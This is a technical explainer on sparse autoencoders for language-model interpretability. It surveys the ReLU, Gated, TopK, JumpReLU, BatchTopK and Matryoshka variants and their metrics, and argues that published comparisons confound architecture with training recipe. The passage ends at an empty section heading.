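# Confounded comparisons of interpretability methods: separating architecture from training recipe

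## Sparse autoencoders and how they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, into pieces that a person may be able to interpret. SAEs are a tool for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Since 2023, research groups have published many SAE variants, such as TopK, Gated and JumpReLU, usually with a chart on which the new variant beats the older ones. Many of these comparisons are confounded, meaning that the new method differs from the old one in several ways at once, so the chart cannot show which difference produced the gain.

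### Model activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer to predict the next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They also take them from inside the MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. The numbers in an MLP layer are its neurons.

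One way to interpret a neuron is to collect the text on which it fires and look for a common theme. Some neurons have one, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret, because nothing in the design ties a meaning to any single coordinate. One could multiply the coordinates by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next set of weights, which would change the coordinates but not the model's output.

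Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, and a network may have more features to store than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so when one feature is active its neighbours appear weakly active too, but rare features are seldom active together and the network can tolerate the interference. Larger spaces have more room for such overlap, because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions,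 but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues called this superposition, but said it was unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks. If something like it happens in language models, the interpretable units are directions that outnumber the neurons, with only a few active on any one token.

### The original sparse autoencoder

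Bricken and colleagues went looking for those directions with an SAE, and so, in parallel, did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns a model activation $x$ into a longer vector $f(x)$, and a decoder turns that back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

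Each entry of $f(x)$ is one latent. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes when it is on, and these columns make up the dictionary. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses nearly the same two equations, but with a general symbol in place of ReLU because many later variants use a different function there.

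Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. This sum is a substitute for the *number* of active latents, which changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimation of the activations.

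As an example of this loss, suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with an L1 sum of 7. It is also exactly 5 times the third direction, with an L1 sum of 5, so the penalty favours the single latent. For the activation (3.6, 0.8), the squared error and the L1 penalty favour different solutions. The first latent at 3 and the third at 1 rebuild it exactly, with an L1 sum of 4. The first latent alone at 3.6 leaves a squared error of 0.64, with an L1 sum of 3.6. The exact solution has the lower loss at $\lambda = 1$ (4 against 4.24), but the sparser one does at $\lambda = 2$ (7.84 against 8).

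Finding the best sparse combination of features is NP-hard in general, and a real encoder has only one linear step and a ReLU to find one. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak method partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

The loss also has a loophole. Halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty. The encoders differ too. Cunningham and colleagues force the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder, but Bricken and colleagues decided against this after finding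 that separate encoder weights help to tell similar latents apart. "The original SAE" can therefore mean any of several designs, and their values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues list a run at 0.004 and Templeton and colleagues use 5, but the two groups scale their activations and losses differently, so we can't tell from these values which group pushed harder for sparsity.

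### Size, sparsity and fidelity

**Width** is the total number of latents in an SAE. An SAE of width 4,096 on a layer of 512 neurons has eight latents per neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer model, and within a year Templeton and colleagues reached a width of about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic.

**L0** is the average number of latents active per input. If 30 latents are active on one token, 50 on the next and 40 on a third, L0 is 40. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for all their SAEs. Most published work stays between 20 and 200, according to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of SAE tests.

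Some of an SAE's nominal width is unused because it contains **dead latents**, which have stopped activating on any input. In practice, researchers check for them on a large sample of text; Templeton and colleagues used ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE of width 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million working latents. The percentage also depends on which text is sampled. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of the latents in one set of SAEs never activated on ten million tokens of a web corpus, but only 1% never activated on text closer to their training data.

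Two measures of fidelity are in common use. **Variance explained** compares the spread of the reconstruction errors with the spread of the activations themselves. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the entries of the vector. If the activations have a total variance of 200 and the errors a variance of 50, the SAE explains 75%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer a normalised error, the squared error divided by that of always guessing the mean activation. In the same example it comes to 0.25, provided the errors average out to zero.

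An SAE could rebuild most of the variance and still lose the part that the model needs. **Loss recovered** tests for this by putting the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activation and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text. With CE for the model's cross-entropy loss (its average penalty on next-token predictions, lower being better), the formula is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

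where $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the whole activation vector with zeros. Take a model with a loss of 3.0 that rises to 3.2 with the SAE in place and to 5.0 with zeros. The SAE has recovered 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%. Bricken and colleagues got 79% from the SAE they studied most closely and 94.5% from a much wider one with a low penalty.

These percentages overstate how good the SAE is, because zeroing a whole layer damages a model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In the most striking case, from Gao and colleagues, an SAE of width 16 million recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

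### Scores for readability

People build SAEs to get latents that mean something, but none of the measures described so far shows whether they do. The two most common scores for this are both based on a classification test.

**Sparse probing** starts from a concept that people have already labelled, such as whether a text is in French. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to locate concepts in ordinary neurons, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to SAEs, testing one latent at a time. Karvonen and colleagues allow several latents, averaging each latent's activation over a text and picking the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They then train a simple classifier on only those $k$ averages and record its accuracy on 1,000 texts it has not seen. If the classifier sorts 850 of them correctly using a single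 latent, the score at $k = 1$ is 0.85. In practice, scores at $k = 1$ are lower. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* an average of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five for a widely used public SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 from raw residual-stream coordinates at the same layer, so the SAE helps, but only modestly.

**Automated interpretability** needs no labelled concepts. One language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they share. In a second call, a language model is given the description, but not the activations, and predicts where the latent will fire in new text. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat". Its description was roughly prepositions and verbs of movement or reversal.

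Papers score those predictions differently. In the 2023 papers, the model predicted how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 by this method. Karvonen and colleagues, following Paulo and colleagues, have the model predict only whether the latent fires somewhere in a passage, and report accuracy over 14 passages, so twelve right answers give 0.86. But ten of the 14 are random passages, on which a typical latent stays off, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.71. Chanin's figure of 0.839 for the same Gemma SAE should be compared with that baseline, not with the 2023 correlations. Chanin also finds in an audit that most of these scores are noisier than researchers assume.

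### The curve of error against L0

Fidelity and sparsity trade off against each other, so a single SAE's reconstruction error is little evidence of its quality by itself. Reducing $\lambda$ lowers the error by letting more latents switch on. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction error against L0, which gives a falling curve for each method. If, at an L0 of 50, method A has a normalised error of 0.30 and method B has 0.25, then B's curve is lower at that point, which is what most papers mean when they call a method better.

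One can read the same gap sideways, as the number of latents needed for a given error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put their main result that way: in typical settings their Gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as the original design for comparable fidelity. (Their charts have loss recovered on the vertical axis, where the better curve is the higher one.)

The argument for wanting a low curve comes from superposition. If an activation is a sum of a few features, a dictionary with the right directions can rebuild it from a few latents, while one with the wrong directions has to combine several latents to represent each feature. In the example above, an SAE without the third direction needs two latents for (3, 4) instead of one.

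By that reasoning, a good dictionary produces a low curve, but a useless one can produce a low curve too. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reserve one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1, the lowest possible curve, but would explain nothing. Real SAEs are far from that limit, but extra width makes low error easier to reach, which is one reason to compare curves at equal width. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. It is still the default evidence, probably because it takes little compute and needs neither labelled data nor a judge.

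A lower curve also affects what researchers build next. Chanin describes a field that progresses through small changes to a penalty, an activation function or an auxiliary loss, with later work building on whichever variant won. That only works if researchers credit the right part. Identifying that part was already difficult in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues changed the standard autoencoder in several ways, including the offset at the input, the separate encoder weights and a procedure for reviving dead latents. They offered intuition and anecdotal evidence for each change, but no rigorous ablation study (an experiment that removes or swaps one part at a time), because they had made the changes at different stages of the project and the changes could interact. Most variants since then have also combined several changes. The Gated SAE, for example, introduced a new encoder and a new loss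 term together, so a lower curve for the whole method doesn't by itself show which part is responsible.

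## What a method name includes

An SAE variant has an **architecture** and a **training recipe**. The architecture is the function that the SAE can compute: its layers, any weights they share, and its activation function, which determines which latents are active and how strongly. The training recipe is everything else that determines the trained SAE, including the losses, initialisation, data and tuned settings. Researchers mostly name variants after the activation function, which is part of the architecture, as in "TopK SAE". But each variant was also introduced with its own training recipe, and later papers changed the recipe while keeping the name.

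### Six SAEs by formula

All six variants below keep the decoder of the original SAE. Five of them start from the same pre-activations, $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$. Some papers subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, but this doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the difference.

The original SAE, with $f_i = \max(z_i, 0)$ and an L1 penalty, handles noise badly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in the Gated paper with a hypothetical latent whose pre-activation is around 2 when its feature is present. When the feature is absent, interference from other features scatters the pre-activation around 0, so a ReLU fires on half of those inputs. Lowering the bias by 1 removes most of these false activations but also turns a true 2 into a 1. Doubling the output restores the 2 but turns a 2.5 into a 3. The L1 penalty also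 shrinks activations. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should be 1 settles at 0.5, because $(1-f)^2 + f$ is smallest there.

Their Gated SAE splits the encoder's work in two. One set of pre-activations decides whether a latent is on, and another decides how strong it is:

$$\pi^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}}, \qquad f_i = H(\pi^{\text{gate}}_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i)$$

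Here $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. To save parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tie the two weight matrices: each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned factor $e^{r_i}$. The step function $H$ has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the ordinary squared error can't train the gate. The loss therefore has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

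The last term reconstructs the input from the gate's pre-activations, using a frozen copy of the decoder. It trains the gate without changing the decoder directions, but requires 50% more compute per update.

Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction and the main loss is only the squared error. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the $nk$ largest entries across $n$ inputs. For example, if $k = 2$ and two inputs have pre-activations (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.4, 0.1), TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 1 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first and only the 2 for the second. The spread can be much wider in practice. One of the paper's SAEs used a single latent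 on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The penalty $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. In the noisy example, a threshold of 1 removes most false alarms and leaves the values 2 and 2.5 unchanged.

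The difficulty is training the thresholds. On any single input, nudging $\theta_i$ usually switches nothing on or off, so the loss has no gradient there. The *average* loss over all inputs does change smoothly, though, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues derive its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

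Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of its pre-activations at the threshold. $I_i$ measures how much the error grows when a latent right at its threshold switches off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty this avoids. If $\lambda$ is larger than $I_i$, the threshold rises. Training estimates the slope from inputs whose pre-activation falls inside a window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. This is a straight-through estimator, a substitute gradient for a step function whose real gradient gives no useful training signal.

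The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, is a change to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} f_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes that ends with the full width, and $1{:}m$ means the first $m$ latents. The earliest latents have to rebuild the input without later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues wanted to stop specialised latents from causing general ones to miss inputs they should cover, as when a latent for words beginning with E stays off for "Elephant". They used BatchTopK as the activation function on Gemma 2 2B and ReLU in a toy model, so the name "Matryoshka" doesn't specify an activation function.

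### What came with each activation function

The table covers the four papers above that introduced a new activation function for SAEs. "Not listed" means the paper gives no rule for the item.

| Part | Gated | TopK | JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of sparsity | L1 penalty on the gate's positive pre-activations | Exactly k latents per input, no penalty | L0 penalty | An average of k latents per input, no penalty |
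| Gradient for the on/off choice | None through the step; the penalty and the extra loss train the gate | Flows only through the latents kept | Window estimate, for the thresholds only | Flows only through the latents kept |
| Auxiliary loss | Second reconstruction, from the gate | Dead latents model the remaining error, with a weight of about 1/32 | None | Same as TopK |
| Resampling of dead latents | Yes | No | No | Not listed |
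| Initialisation | Not listed | Encoder parallel to decoder, scaled so that outputs match inputs in size | Encoder is the decoder's transpose; thresholds at 0.001 | Not listed |
| Decoder directions | Length one | Length one | Length one | Not listed |
| Schedules | Learning-rate warm-up, repeated after each resampling | Constant learning rate, running average of the weights | Warm-up of the learning rate (1,000 steps) and of the penalty (10,000 steps) | None listed |
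| Change after training | None | Optional: another k, or a fixed threshold | None | A fixed threshold replaces the batch rule |

No two columns match, and the baselines in these papers also had their own recipes. In the Gated paper's experiments on its two larger models, the Gated SAEs used a learning rate of 0.0003, while the ReLU baselines used 0.00075 or 0.001 and a differently scaled error term. The baselines also had 50% more latents, to make up for the extra compute Gated SAEs need. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from rescaling the error term and didn't tune the scaling further.

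An item in the table can matter for one method and hardly at all for another. Fixing the length of the decoder directions is one way to close the L1 penalty's loophole, but neither TopK nor an L0 penalty has that loophole. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found that JumpReLU's curves were unchanged without the fixed length, although they did not explore this fully. Gao and colleagues found that fixing the length still slightly lowered the error of TopK SAEs, and they kept it.

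### Two recipes called JumpReLU

In the January 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described how Anthropic's interpretability team was training its SAEs. The team used the JumpReLU activation function and credited Google DeepMind's paper for techniques, but changed most of the training recipe.

| Part | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the jump | Thresholds only | All parameters |
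| Sparsity penalty | Number of active latents | Sum of tanh(4 × activation × decoder length) |
| Extra loss | None | "Pre-act loss", a small penalty on latents that are off |
| Scale of the inputs | Mean squared length of 1 | Mean length of √n, for n dimensions |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 (its logarithm starts at 0.1) |
| Window width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Starting encoder weights | Decoder's transpose | Decoder's transpose times n/m, for m latents |
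| Starting encoder bias | Not listed | Set so that about 10,000 latents fire per input |
| Decoder directions | Length one | Free, then rescaled to length one after training |
| Penalty schedule | Full strength after 10,000 steps | Rises linearly over the whole run |
| Learning rate | 0.00007, after a short warm-up | About 0.0002, falling to zero over the last 20% |
| Momentum setting of the optimiser (Adam's β₁) | 0 | 0.9 |
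| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

Some of the differences in these rows change the SAE's training signal. In the Google DeepMind recipe, the penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reconstruct the input, much as in a TopK SAE. In the Anthropic recipe, the penalty also acts on the weights.

The tanh penalty is a smooth substitute for counting active latents. It depends on the length of each latent's contribution to the reconstruction, which is the latent's activation times the length of its decoder direction. A contribution of length 0.1 incurs 0.38 of the full penalty, one of length 0.5 incurs 0.96, and one of length 1 incurs practically all of it. Beyond that point, a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the tanh penalty pushes strong latents down much less than L1 does.

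The windows are also very different. At the start of training, a Google DeepMind threshold is trained on pre-activations between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and an Anthropic threshold on those between about 0.1 and 2.1. Part of the difference comes from how the inputs are scaled. Inputs with 2,500 dimensions have a typical length of 1 in Google DeepMind's recipe and 50 in Anthropic's, so relative to the input, Anthropic's window is about 40 times as wide. This comparison is rough because the two encoders also start at different scales. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the gradient estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

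The Google DeepMind recipe warms up the penalty over 10,000 steps, or about 40 million tokens, which is 0.5% of the 8 billion tokens in its main runs. The Anthropic penalty reaches full strength only at the last step.

Conerly and colleagues wrote that they "haven't extensively ablated all the decisions here" and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary ones from a lab meeting. They singled out the pre-act loss as very helpful against dead latents and believe the starting bias is important for the same reason, but they gave no measurements for either.

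Chanin has tried both recipes, and in his experience the Google DeepMind one needs about 2 billion tokens. For the first billion or so, L0 hardly drops and raising the penalty seems to do nothing. He never got it to work in a toy model. The Anthropic recipe trained easily, including in toy models, and L0 moved when he changed the penalty. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the default settings of their DeepMind recipe carried over quite reliably to other models and layers. Their main runs were four times as long as the 2 billion tokens Chanin mentions, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

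Chanin's account comes from experience rather than a matched test that holds the model, data and tuning effort fixed while the recipe changes. Even a matched test of the two complete recipes would leave a dozen possible causes of any difference. The narrow window is a plausible cause, since few pre-activations land in it and the thresholds therefore get little training signal. But the slower penalty schedule or the gradients to the encoder could also explain what he saw.

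### TopK and Gated recipes vary too

Gao and colleagues' TopK SAE included an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept that loss when they used TopK as a comparison method, but replaced the exact choice of the k largest entries with a faster approximation after checking that the two performed similarly. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) lists squared error as the only term in its TopK SAE's training objective. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a BatchTopK SAE that also trains on squared error alone but resamples up to 2% of dead latents every ten epochs.

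Gao and colleagues also tried Multi-TopK, which adds the loss at $4k$, divided by 8, to the loss at $k$. An ordinary TopK SAE gets much worse when it uses many more latents than it did in training. Multi-TopK fixes this but does slightly worse at $k$. So two SAEs with the same activation function and the same $k$ can be at different points on the error curve if they were trained with different losses.

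The Gated SAE has at least two recipes, and both appear in *Jumping Ahead*. The original uses resampling. The other multiplies each gate activation in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction, lets the extra reconstruction term train the decoder as well, starts the decoder directions at length 0.1 and does no resampling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar curves from the two, but at one of the three layers they studied, the original recipe left around 40% of the latents dead. The earlier Gated SAE paper found that letting the extra reconstruction term train the decoder hurts when nothing else changes, so its effect may depend on the rest of the recipe.

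### Different names for one function

The opposite confusion also occurs: two names can refer to the same architecture. A Gated SAE with tied weights is a JumpReLU SAE, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed in an appendix to the Gated paper. Take a single latent, leave out the decoder offset, and write $\rho = e^{r}$ for the factor that links the two sets of weights, so that $w_{\text{mag}} = \rho\, w_{\text{gate}}$. The gate is open when

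$$w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$$

Multiplying by $\rho$, which is positive, gives

$$w_{\text{mag}} \cdot x + \rho\, b_{\text{gate}} > 0$$

Now let $z = w_{\text{mag}} \cdot x + b_{\text{mag}}$, the pre-activation that sets the latent's strength. Adding $b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$ to both sides turns the condition into

$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

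So the latent outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ when $z$ exceeds $\theta$ and zero otherwise. This is exactly the JumpReLU rule if $\theta$ is positive, and a plain ReLU if $\theta$ is zero or negative. For example, if $\rho = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = -0.5$, then $\theta = 1.5$. An input with $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = 1.2$ opens the gate and gives $z = 1.9$, which is above the threshold. An input with $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = 0.9$ leaves the gate shut and gives $z = 1.3$, which is below it.

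Conversely, setting $\rho = 1$ and $b_{\text{gate}} = b_{\text{mag}} - \theta$ turns any JumpReLU latent into a Gated one. The forum announcement of the JumpReLU paper, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, describes the new method as "Gated SAEs++".

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width on activations from Gemma 2 9B, each for 8 billion tokens. Their main result was that the JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful at a given L0. The Gated SAEs had tied weights, so they could compute everything the JumpReLU SAEs could, and their activation function can't be why they did worse. The gap must come from training, which here includes the penalty, the gradient estimator, the extra reconstruction term and the tuned settings.

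BatchTopK SAEs also become JumpReLU SAEs after training. During training, whether a latent fires on one text depends on which other texts are in the batch, which would be awkward when the SAE is used later. So Bussmann and colleagues average the smallest positive activation from each of a number of batches, and then use that average as a single threshold for every latent. The threshold only approximates the batch rule, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two as equivalent. If the cutoff is 1.6 in one batch and 2.4 in another, the threshold becomes 2, and an activation of 1.8 that was kept in the first batch is now set to zero.

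Papers also set the threshold in different ways. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* estimates it from statistics collected during training, Bussmann and colleagues calibrate it in the Matryoshka paper to preserve the intended average L0, and *VFUSE* (2026) uses a learned value. Two BatchTopK SAEs with identical weights could therefore have different L0s at inference.

TopK fits the same pattern. Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK encoder without its bias term is a JumpReLU encoder whose threshold adjusts to each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass. They also replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. The fixed threshold worked as well as TopK when L0 was below its training value, and worse when L0 was above it.

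### The proximal view

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, connect ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK through an older method for finding sparse codes. Suppose the dictionary $D$ and offset $b$ are already known, and the task is to find a code $v$ that rebuilds $x$ while keeping some sparsity cost $r(v)$ low. The proximal gradient method alternates between a step that reduces the error and a step that imposes sparsity. The sparsity step is the proximal operator of $r$:

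$$\mathrm{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert_2^2 + r(v)$$

The proximal operator $\mathrm{prox}_r(u)$ returns the vector that best balances staying close to $u$ against keeping the penalty $r$ small. One iteration of the proximal gradient method, starting from zero with step size 1, gives $\mathrm{prox}_r(D^\top x - D^\top b)$. Replacing $D^\top$ with learned weights and $-D^\top b$ with a learned bias turns this into an SAE encoder, and the choice of $r$ determines the activation function.

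Assume that codes have no negative entries. If $r$ is $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries, the best choice for each entry is $\max(u_i - \lambda, 0)$, a ReLU with a shifted cutoff. If $r$ is $\lambda$ times the *number* of non-zero entries, keeping a positive $u_i$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and dropping it adds $u_i^2/2$, so the best choice is to keep it when $u_i > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is JumpReLU. If $r$ is zero for codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries and infinite for all others, TopK gives the best code. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pre-activations 3 and 0.8 become 2.5 and 0.3 under the ReLU rule, but 3 and 0 under the JumpReLU rule.

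Zhu and colleagues present this as a principled explanation for why JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU. It does identify one real difference, which is that the shifted ReLU subtracts something from every active latent and the other two don't. But the result concerns only the form of the encoder, and it pairs each activation function with one particular penalty. Actual SAEs often use other pairings. The Gated SAE combines the JumpReLU function with an L1 penalty, and Anthropic's recipe combines it with a tanh penalty. A trained JumpReLU SAE also learns its thresholds, one per latent, from estimated gradients instead of getting them from $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. So although the proximal view is good evidence that the three functions belong to one family, it only weakly supports conclusions about why one trained SAE scored better than another.

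### When are two SAEs the same?

A workable test treats architecture and recipe separately. Two SAEs of equal width, compared in the form people use after training, share an architecture if, whatever weights either one has, the other can be given weights that activate the same latents and produce the same reconstruction on every input. They share a recipe if the same training script could produce both, except for lines that must differ because the architectures do.

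Two runs that differ only in their random seed have the same architecture and training recipe. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic versions of JumpReLU have the same architecture but different recipes, and so do a Gated SAE with tied weights and a JumpReLU SAE (apart from latents whose threshold is zero or negative). A Matryoshka SAE that uses BatchTopK has the same architecture as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, since the nested loss is used only during training.

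These papers less often compare different architectures under a shared recipe. The comparison of TopK and BatchTopK by Bussmann and colleagues comes closest, since they gave both the same optimiser settings, batch size, number of tokens and auxiliary loss. The two differ in the selection rule and the threshold that replaces it after training. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues and the original Gated SAE share neither an architecture nor a recipe.

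The hardest case is comparing a converted BatchTopK SAE, which has one threshold shared by all latents, with a JumpReLU SAE, which has a threshold for each latent. Whether they share an architecture depends on the decoder-norm rule, which most papers mention only among their training details. If decoder directions can have any length, the two architectures are the same, because each JumpReLU latent can be rescaled to use the shared threshold. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 2 and the shared threshold is 1, halving the latent's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder direction lowers its threshold to 1. The latent is still active on the same inputs and contributes the same amount to the reconstruction. If the recipe fixes every decoder direction at length one, as in *VFUSE*, this rescaling isn't possible and JumpReLU can compute more.

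## What a head-to-head comparison can show

A paper that introduces an SAE variant usually argues for it along these lines:

1. At the same L0, the TopK SAE has a lower reconstruction error than the ReLU SAE.
2. The two SAEs have different activation functions.
3. Therefore TopK is a better activation function than ReLU.

The conclusion follows from the first two statements only with the added premise that the two SAEs differed in nothing else, or that their other differences had no effect on the error. Papers seldom state this premise. The methods in the previous section did differ in other ways, so the argument depends on those differences having had no effect.

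The TopK paper is a good test case because Gao and colleagues describe their baselines in detail. They title two sets of charts "Comparison between TopK and other activation functions", but the SAEs in those charts also differ in other ways. On GPT-2 small, the ReLU and Gated SAEs had four rounds of resampling instead of TopK's auxiliary loss. The ReLU SAEs trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, and the Gated SAEs trained for six. The encoders' initial scales also differed.

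Gao and colleagues have some evidence that these differences were harmless. Their baselines had few dead latents, generally no more than the TopK SAEs, so dead latents probably didn't make the baselines perform worse. Resampling may have other effects, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it increased both L0 and loss recovered. Gao and colleagues also found that changing the encoder's starting scale either had no effect on the error or made it slightly worse. But they tested this on TopK SAEs, and the starting scale could still matter for ReLU SAEs.

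### Architecture, recipe and score

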